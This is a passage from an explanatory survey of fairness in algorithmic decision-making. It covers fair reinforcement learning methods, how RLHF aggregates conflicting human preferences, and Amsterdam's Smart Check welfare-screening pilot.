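Siddique and colleagues prove that the best policy with memory or randomness is at least as good as the best policy without it. This is true almost by definition, since a policy can ignore its memory or give one action a probability of 1. The theorems do not establish their stronger claim that memory and randomness improve fairness. The examples show that they can, but not how often they do.

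### Training with a generalised Gini function

Standard reinforcement learning relies on adding up rewards one step at a time. This does not work directly for most welfare functions, because how much a reward adds to welfare depends on the total each party has received or will receive.

Siddique and colleagues adapt *Q-learning*, which estimates the future return of each available action. Their neural network estimates a separate return for each party. Their method then picks the action with the highest Gini score, whereas a common multi-objective version of Q-learning picks the one with the highest weighted sum of returns. A second version of their method adds past rewards to the state, and a third also chooses actions at random with learned probabilities. The network takes the weights as an input, so users can change them after training.

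They tested the methods on three simulated problems:

- keeping both sea otters and the abalone they eat from extinction;
- collecting gold, gems and stones on a 5 × 5 grid;
- choosing which of seven products to advertise in an online shop.

In all three tests, their methods achieved higher welfare scores than existing multi-objective methods. On the grid, the version with memory and randomness scored highest but collected the three resources less evenly than the simpler versions. This is possible because a Gini score also rises with the total collected. The parties are species, resources and products, so the tests show whether the algorithm can balance several rewards, but not whether affected people would consider the balance fair.

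### Learning from logged data

A hospital cannot let a system try out treatments at random to see what happens. Kim and colleagues therefore designed FairDICE to learn from a log of past situations, decisions and rewards. It can maximise the Nash product of expected returns or another alpha-fair function:

1. It learns a weight for each party. For the Nash product, the weight is 1 divided by the party's expected return, so parties that are doing badly count for more. In the example with returns of 1.83 and 2.75, the weights are 0.55 and 0.36.
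2. It estimates the future value of each state under these weights, and uses the estimates to score every decision in the log.
3. It trains a new policy to imitate the logged decisions, giving more importance to those with higher scores.

The setting β controls how strongly the method penalises policies that behave very differently from the log, which contains little evidence about decisions that nobody tried. If β is very high, the policy simply imitates the log. In the example with two actions, if the log contains the first action 70% of the time, one version of the method takes it 66% of the time instead of the ideal 58%.

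The penalty also ensures that there is a single best policy. With the learned weights alone, both actions in the example have a weighted sum of 2, so the best lottery scores no higher than any other choice.

FairDICE's policies have no memory, so the method aims for fair expected returns and does not guarantee that any single run is fair.

Kim and colleagues first tested FairDICE in a small simulated building with three goals, one for each objective, using a log of 300 random walks. A policy that maximised the sum of the returns favoured the nearest goal and scored 0.50 on Jain's index of equality, where 1 means equal returns. FairDICE scored 0.996, and its total return was only about 5% lower.

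Kim and colleagues also reported good results on simulated robots, where objectives such as speed and energy use compete. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that these results came from imitating the log rather than from the method. An error in the code multiplied each decision's term in the training loss by all the scores instead of its own, which gave every decision the same importance. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error, which also explains why β had seemed to make so little difference.

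The error did not affect the tests in the simulated building, and Adema and colleagues reproduced those results. On the robots, once they had tuned β, the corrected method was usually about as good as plain imitation and clearly better on one dataset. Most values of β made it worse than imitation, and no rule for choosing β worked across datasets. An organisation might therefore have to find a good policy by trying several in the real world, which learning from a log is supposed to avoid.

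Results also depended on how fair the past decisions were. When 80% of the goal visits in the building's log were to one goal, FairDICE's equality score fell from about 0.9 to between 0.7 and 0.8. In another test, a simulated government distributed resources among 100 people in overlapping groups, and groups that had received more tended to get better options later. FairDICE came close to a fair policy when the log came from random decisions, but failed when it came from a government that always favoured one group. An organisation may want such a method because its past decisions were unfair, so this is a serious limitation.

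### A few policies for many welfare functions

Organisations often do not know which welfare function they want. Kim, Moondra and colleagues therefore compute a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal policy for each welfare function in a family. They use the *generalised p-means*, which rank outcomes in the same way as the alpha-fair family when p = 1 − α, so very low values of p approach max-min and p = 1 gives the sum.

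The organisation first sets a target, such as 90% of the highest possible welfare. The algorithm then works through the family:

1. It finds the best policy for a very low p, close to max-min.
2. It searches for a higher p up to which that policy still meets the target.
3. It adds the best policy for the new p and repeats the search until it reaches the sum.

The number of policies needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, and its upper limit does not depend on the number of parties. The algorithm works for both expected returns and welfare in each run.

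The table shows the portfolios' results in three tests. Each percentage is the lowest share of the best possible welfare that a portfolio achieved across the values of p the researchers checked.

| Problem | Parties | One policy | Three policies | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 4 routes | 66% | 97% | 99% (10 policies) |
| Aid after a disaster | 12 groups of neighbourhoods | 71% | 94% | 100% (5 policies) |
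| Health calls | Social and demographic groups | 92% | 98% | 100% (7 policies) |

Portfolios of three policies based on randomly chosen values of p achieved 65%, 89% and 93%. The "best possible" welfare was the best among policies the researchers had already trained, so all these percentages could be lower if a better policy exists outside that set. Larger portfolios were not always better. With eight policies, the taxi portfolio fell to 87%, probably because of randomness in training.

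The taxi and disaster problems are synthetic, but the health calls come from a real programme. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends weekly voice messages about maternal and child health, and health workers phone a limited number of participants to keep them engaged. The portfolio's policies favour different age and education groups, so staff could compare three plans for the calls instead of debating values of p. The experiment used only existing data and a model of how participants respond. Before using one of these policies, ARMMAN would need to check the model for each group, because an error could direct calls away from the people who would benefit most.

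## Whose preferences should a language model learn when people disagree?

The methods described so far start from a numerical score for how good an outcome is for each party. Companies that train chatbots usually have only people's judgements of which of two answers is better. When people disagree, how the company combines their judgements determines whose preferences the chatbot follows.

### Pooling comparisons is a vote

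The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer y a score r(y). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers y to another answer z is 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%.
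3. They train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step fits one set of scores for everybody, so it treats disagreement as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step is a voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the points-based Borda count. This happens because, at the best fit, the predicted share of comparisons each answer wins equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the answer that wins the largest share gets the highest score.

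Suppose 60 out of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, the Borda scores are:

- A: 60 × 2 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 40 × 1 = 40

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

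B is a reasonable compromise here because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and that critics think this rewards bland answers.

Training can magnify small differences in score. If the original model gives the three answers equally often, mild optimisation makes it give B 51% of the time and A 38%. Optimisation ten times as strong raises B's share to 95%.

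The result also depends on which answers people see. Suppose the sample contains four paraphrases of B instead of one, and people have no overall preference among the paraphrases. Each paraphrase then wins 58% of its comparisons on average, while A still wins 60%, so A comes first even though nobody's preferences have changed. Developers can correct for this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but they have to decide what counts as similar.

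Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently, because they compute all scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank an answer below one that everybody considers worse.

### What developers say they do

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states that all the leading AI companies use RLHF, and quotes older statements in which OpenAI and Google say that they used it to improve their models. Neither company explains in these statements how it combines conflicting judgements.

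Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the judgements on each pair of answers to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule, although it looks like data cleaning. In the example, A beats both other answers by 60 to 40, so it now replaces the earlier winner as the highest-scoring answer, and the 40 people who rank it last get nothing they want.

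Another approach, Constitutional AI, relies on written principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that people can also disagree about which principles to include, and that someone still has to decide what to do when they conflict.

The alternatives below are researchers' proposals, not descriptions of what these companies do.

### The same opinions under different rules

Suppose everyone in the example values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last choice at 0. The table shows how often each method would give A or B, and the resulting average utilities. None of the methods would give C.

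| Method | A | B | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF, strongly optimised | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote on each pair, or Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Max-min between the groups | 33% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| In proportion to group size | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Personalised | To the 60 | To the 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

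Pooled RLHF has the highest average of the methods that treat all users alike, but only because of the assumed utilities. If the group of 60 valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.5, always giving B would average 0.46, while always giving A would still average 0.60. Nobody's ranking would change, so rankings alone can't show which answer is better on average.

### How much can a method lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this missing information matters. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

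In this model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose somewhat randomly. The parameter β determines how reliably they choose the answer they value more. If β is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, but an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only about 62% of the time.

Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β at 5, every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority chooses more reliably than the majority, which offsets its smaller size. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but the pooled comparisons don't show which answer is special.

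Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, this is about 2.5.

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit without using scores. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. If one answer wins a majority against every other, as A does in the example, the model always gives that answer. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, the model gives each answer a third of the time.

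When developers impose no penalty for moving away from the original model, the distortion of pooled RLHF is at least about twice the limit for large β, and at most the limit squared (6.4 for β = 5). With the usual penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β when people mostly compare answers that the original model rarely gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may inaccurately score the answers that the language model has to choose between.

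Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch, rather than disagreement itself, causes the exponential loss. They prove that a version of RLHF with capped rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible when the compared answers are distributed like the original model's output. This suggests that developers should collect comparisons of answers their model is likely to give.

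These theorems cover worst cases, so they don't show how much real users lose. Nash learning has the better guarantee, but its average in the table is lower than pooled RLHF's. Distortion measures only average utility, so a method with low distortion can still give a minority nothing.

Asking each person more questions would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal what types of people there are and how common each type is. Developers could then maximise any welfare function they chose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) cautions that methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model, all need a great deal of data to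 learn the best policy, although feedback from every type of user makes learning it possible.

### A reward model for each group

**MaxMin-RLHF** divides the people who compare answers into groups and fits a separate reward model for each. It then trains the language model to maximise the average reward of the group that scores lowest, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In the example, the trained model gives A a third of the time and B two thirds, so both groups have a utility of 0.67.

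The result would be the same if one group had 99 people and the other had 1. The 99 would lose a third of the utility they get from always seeing A, to raise the one person's utility from 0 to 0.67. A small group with extreme preferences can therefore have a very large influence.

Comparisons of answers also don't provide the utility levels that max-min needs to compare groups. If we add 5 to every score from one group's reward model, the model predicts the same choices, but the group looks better off. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point.

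A small group's reward model is also less accurate because it has fewer comparisons to learn from. If a group contributes 100 out of 10,000 comparisons, the error in its reward model is roughly ten times what it would be with all 10,000. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this with a reward model in two parts. One part, trained on everyone's comparisons, measures traits of an answer that several groups may care about, such as correctness. The other contains each group's weights on those traits. The training objective is still max-min.

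They tested the method on film reviews and school maths problems, using formulas to simulate the preferences of a majority and a minority. With the maths problems, for example, the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
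|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A max-min policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and about 0.42 on maths, so both methods fell well short. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On maths, sharing did worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own. MaxMin-RLHF also scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

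Mukherjee and colleagues also state a theorem in which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That seems too optimistic, because a group's weights can be learned only from its own comparisons, and if it contributed none, its weights could be anything.

Developers may not know who belongs to which group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, instead sorted 60 simulated people into three clusters by the answers they preferred, and fitted a reward model to each cluster. Compared with a single model fitted to the pooled preferences, this reduced the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points and raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. But the pooled model was a weak baseline, because it was less accurate than random guessing. They attribute the original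 gap to majority dominance, although the three simulated groups were the same size. They also tested only the reward models and did not use them to train a language model.

### Answers in proportion to support

When two groups are almost equal in size, pooled RLHF and Nash learning can produce a model that follows only one group's preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, a strongly optimised model always gives that answer. If two people in a hundred then switch their preference to the other answer, the model always gives that one instead.

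Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pooled comparisons don't reveal those shares exactly, but they do limit them. If only 40% of people prefer B to A, at most 40% can rank B first. The method therefore works in two steps:

1. For each answer, find its lowest share of support against any other answer. In the example, this is 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C.
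2. Divide each number by their total, which here is 100%. The model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

When the lowest shares add up to more than 100%, the result is only approximately proportional. If they total 150%, an answer that 30% of people rank first will appear at least 20% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that when there are many answers, no method using only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group a large fraction of its proportional share.

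They also prove that proportionality conflicts with always choosing an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Their method has a setting that moves it gradually from one principle to the other.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, pooled RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the proportional method. The proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while pooled RLHF and Nash learning gave nothing to at least one group's favourite film.

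They also trained a small language model on two datasets. On a simulated survey about favourite colours, the proportional method gave every colour at least 9% of its proportional share, compared with 0% for a standard method, but the model's answers beat the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% under the standard method. The differences were smaller on ordinary instructions, where another AI model simulated the preferences. For preferences about the level of expertise in an answer, the lowest share rose only from 13% to 14%.

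The method counts only people's first choices. In the example, the group of 40 gets its least favourite answer 60% of the time, although B is acceptable to everyone. An extreme answer also appears in proportion to the number of people who rank it first, even if everyone else considers it terrible. Because the model has no information about which group a user belongs to, many people receive answers meant for somebody else.

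### A minimum for each person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Their method then gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

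They applied this to real comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 people. Maximising average utility and pooled RLHF both left some people worse off than they would have been with a model that chose between answers at random. The guarantee prevented this but lowered average utility, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of that loss came from protecting a few people, so, as with max-min, those with the most unusual preferences can affect the result far more than others. The study estimated people's utilities from their choices, using only 15 features of each answer, and did not ask whether they were happier with the resulting model.

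### Incentives to misreport

People who know how a developer combines their judgements may get a result they prefer by lying. In the example, pooled RLHF gives B when everyone answers honestly. If the group of 60 pretends to prefer C to B, the Borda scores become 120 for A, 80 for B and 100 for C, so A wins. A would also win if just over 20 of them lied.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under both MaxMin-RLHF and an existing method that maximises average utility. Under the second method, one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

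A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best average utility, or 10% for ten people. For example, a rule that always follows the same person is strategyproof but may be terrible for everyone else.

They propose fitting a reward model for each person and taking the median of each parameter, with some allowance for uncertainty. If three people give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2. The third person can't change it by claiming a weight of 60, whereas the average would rise from 3 to 21. With enough data, people gain little by lying. If there are also many people, the result approaches the best average utility. But the theorem requires the model to be able to adjust each feature of its answers independently, which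 is unlikely if, for example, more detailed answers are also longer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF can itself be strategyproof. This requires, among other things, that people choose consistently and that the model faces the same choices in use as in training. The model must also choose answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. On average, this has the same effect as picking a person at random for each question and following their choice. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only when they are picked. Strong optimisation removes this protection, which is why lying works in the example.

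The proportional method limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences, but doesn't eliminate the gain. A group with a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2, so a group of 20% can't raise it above 60%. In the film test, lying raised the chance that the model would recommend a group's favourite by 6.1 percentage points on average under pooled RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under a version of the proportional method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

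### Different answers for different people

Personalisation avoids many of these conflicts, because a chatbot can give different people different answers. Few people provide enough feedback to train a model of their own, so most methods use a shared model and a handful of each user's choices to estimate how that user differs from others.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap, as when a user is both a doctor and a beginner at programming. Training a separate model for each combination of groups would be impractical, since 20 groups can form over a million combinations. The algorithm instead keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group. It combines the probabilities for all of a user's groups to choose an answer, and updates them after the user compares two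 answers.

With enough data, every group gets the same distortion limit that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but a group with 1% of users requires about ten times as many total comparisons as a group with 10%.

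The researchers tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the utility of its best single policy instead of 78%. The algorithm also reduced distortion for every group in a test with six answers to one question, but a language model had generated the ratings in that test. Both tests are much simpler than open-ended conversation. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

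Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see. They describe other forms of *pluralistic alignment*, which means designing AI systems to reflect several perspectives. For example, a chatbot could show several answers side by side or write a statement that people with different views can accept. On a contested political question, a user who saw several answers would learn that people disagree, which a personalised answer might hide.

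Personalisation also works only when an answer mainly affects the person who receives it. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied people's preferences about both chatbot answers and who should receive a donated kidney. Two people can each get the chatbot answer they prefer, but if they disagree about which patient should get the kidney, at least one of them will not get their preferred outcome.

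## Who decides the balance between fairness and other goals?

If two people disagree about which patient should get a donated kidney, someone has to decide whose preference counts for more, and the same is true of many decisions in lending, hiring and welfare benefits. An organisation can let its developers set the balance, let the people affected negotiate over which point on the frontier to choose, or ask people what they prefer and fit a welfare function to their answers. Lawmakers and courts can also rule out some options.

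### When developers decide

If a developer trains a model to minimise its errors plus λ times a measure of unfairness, whoever sets λ decides how much weight fairness gets relative to accuracy. In the lending example, the value of λ determined whether 300 people got loans. A developer can try many values, keep the one whose results suit the employer, and then claim to have chosen it on principle. Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the units used to measure errors and unfairness.

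Developers often choose the measure of unfairness too. In Amsterdam, that choice affected who bore the burden of a welfare system's mistakes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. They found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes the project.

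The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee would check each flagged application before a full investigation, and a different employee would make the final decision.

A technical analysis by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

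| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

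That aim is reasonable, but it does not protect all innocent applicants equally. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigation. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the model would have flagged 34% of innocent non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of innocent Dutch ones.

To correct the model, Amsterdam *reweighted* its training data, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who needed investigation and non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the rest. Suppose the records include 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. A common formula gives a weight of 1.25 to the cases that should count more and 0.83 to the others. Each group then counts as 50 cases that needed investigation and 50 that did not, so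 the model has less reason to treat signs of a non-Western background as suspicious.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and then used the reweighted version in a live pilot in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

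| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Even in the tests, reweighting widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged. It also widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often, and everyone else. A poor model can often improve on several measures at once, and the theorems do not prove Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

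In the pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. One likely reason is that more than half of the training cases needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's threshold was too low for ordinary applications. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but the threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

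Some of the reversal may be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would differ from the men's rate by only about 1.4 standard errors. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because the two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel.

Representatives of welfare recipients had opposed the system from the start. In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and advocates. The committee's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the committee asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that the system affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its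 elected council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, the gerrymandering problem Kearns and colleagues describe. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. Members of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimates it spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

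The process was still unfair after the pilot stopped, because caseworkers took over again. The city's own analysis had found that they, like the model in the pilot, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. A fair comparison would have held the caseworkers and the model to the same standard.

The Participation Council could influence which variables the model used, but not whether the city would use a model. Negotiations over a frontier can be limited in the same way, because a frontier includes only the options that someone decided to compare.

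### Negotiating over a frontier

Gupta and colleagues want stakeholders to see the attainable trade-offs before they commit to a definition of fairness, and then to choose a policy together. This should help, because people may otherwise demand a fairness constraint without knowing how much it would set back other goals. It also makes it harder for a developer to choose the weight on each objective without others noticing the trade-off it implies.

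People can still disagree after seeing the options. When two parties want opposite things, any move along the frontier makes one of them worse off, so the result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose the lender in the first section negotiates with a regulator who wants to close the gap between the groups. If *Keep* applies when they fail to agree, the lender can reject every proposal and earn 1,400. The lender earns only 800 if *Cut* applies instead and the regulator rejects every proposal.

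Whoever draws the frontier also influences the decision by choosing the objectives. In the same example, *Cut* disappears from the chart if the objectives are the two groups' separate utilities instead of the gap between them.

Rahman and colleagues let stakeholders negotiate the weights given to eight fairness measures. In a case study on the COMPAS data, public safety advocates want people with similar risks to get similar predictions, and civil rights organisations want equal average predictions across racial groups.

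| Weights on the individual and group measures | Individual measure | Group measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 0.70–0.73 | 0.55–0.64 | 96.6% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

(Each range in the first row covers four related measures.) With equal weights, the civil rights organisations get most of what they want, while the public safety advocates get no more than they would have had without any fairness training. Because equal weights can produce such uneven results, stakeholders should negotiate over the results rather than over the weights.

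The case study is only an illustration, because Rahman and colleagues inferred the groups' preferences from the literature without consulting any stakeholders. Its accuracy is also suspiciously high. Mondal and colleagues' most accurate model reached only 65% on COMPAS, so the case study's data may have included information that revealed the outcome.

### Learning a welfare function from people's choices

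Researchers can estimate how much weight people put on the worse-off by asking them to choose between two outcomes, because most people can make such a choice even though few could state the weight itself.

In the earlier example of Ana and Carl, suppose a person's views fit a generalised Gini function with weight w on the worse-off person, where w is between 1/2 and 1. Policy P, (10, 2), scores 10 − 8w, and policy Q, (6, 5), scores 6 − w. If they choose Q over P, w must be above 4/7. If they then prefer (12, 4) to Q, 12 − 8w must exceed 6 − w, so w must be between 4/7 and 6/7. Real answers are less consistent, so researchers usually estimate how likely someone is to choose each option, as developers do when they fit reward models for chatbots.

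This approach gives influence to whoever picks the questions and the form of the function. For example, a Gini function with decreasing positive weights never gives policy R, (4, 4), a higher score than Q, so it would misrepresent the views of someone who thinks levelling down is sometimes right.

People can also exaggerate their views to pull an average towards them. Taking the median instead makes this harder, but that protection can fail when people are deciding several weights at once.

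WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, let people vote through models of their own preferences. It worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that matches donated food with organisations that need it:

1. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of hypothetical recipients, which differed in features such as poverty and distance.
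2. The researchers used the answers to build a model of each participant's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rules.
3. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs. The researchers reported that the project made both the process and the distribution of food fairer and exposed inconsistencies in the charity's decisions. But someone still had to decide whom to invite, which features to describe and how many votes each type of stakeholder would get.

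### What people say is fair

Surveys can reach more people than a project like WeBuildAI, but the answers depend on what researchers ask. In a 2020 experiment by Galen Harrison and colleagues, 502 online workers each compared two imperfect models for bail decisions. They tended to prefer a model with equal false positive rates across racial groups to one with equal accuracy. However, every trade-off had sizeable shares of participants with strong preferences on each side.

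Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause (2019) instead chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers, to find the definition of fairness that best matched that person's judgements. Demographic parity was the best match for most people, even after the researchers had explained the alternatives. Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues (2019) asked people about ways to divide loan money between two applicants, and the most popular was to divide it in proportion to their repayment rates. When the researchers also mentioned the applicants' race, the answers showed some support for affirmative action.

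These studies used different scenarios and offered different options, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. But a company could cite whichever one supports the definition it already wants. Results from one country also may not apply elsewhere. Dai and Xiao cite psychological research which found that people in individualist cultures tend to favour rewards in proportion to contribution, while people in collectivist cultures put more emphasis on equality and need, especially within their own group.

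Interviews can reveal concerns that a survey leaves out. In interviews, the Kiva employees mentioned in the first section described many ideas of fairness, some of which conflicted. Their answers are evidence of how a platform's staff think about fairness, but not of what its lenders and borrowers want.

### Should organisations keep contradictory measures?

If people disagree about which measure is right, an organisation could keep several measures so that nobody's view is dropped, as Dai and Xiao recommend. Amsterdam's experience supports checking more than one gap, because the city did not check how Smart Check treated applicants with children and missed a gap that the journalists found.

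Dai and Xiao also argue that each measure captures only part of what fairness means, as an IQ test captures only part of intelligence. This is another good reason to report several measures, but not a way to choose between them.

A third argument is that training on conflicting objectives makes models work better on new data, because a model cannot succeed by exploiting the quirks of one measure. The evidence for this is weak. One example offered in support combines two computer vision tasks. Another adds privacy protection to a medical imaging model, which performed 5% better at an outside hospital and 2% worse on the original hospital's data. Neither example involves contradictory definitions of fairness. Rahman and colleagues provide slightly more relevant evidence. They found that, in a few cases, giving some weight to a second fairness measure improved both measures.

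The tolerances that Dai and Xiao propose would give whoever sets them a great deal of power. Amsterdam's original model had gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants of 4 percentage points in the false positive share, 6 in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, and 18 in each of the other two measures. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model would have passed on the false positive share, which was the city's chosen measure, even though it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants.

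They also propose a document for each measure that explains its limits and whose values it reflects. The document would be more useful if it also recorded who set the tolerance and why.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Legal limits give influence to legislators, judges and people who can afford to sue. US law distinguishes *disparate treatment* from *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, while disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in a 1971 employment case, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

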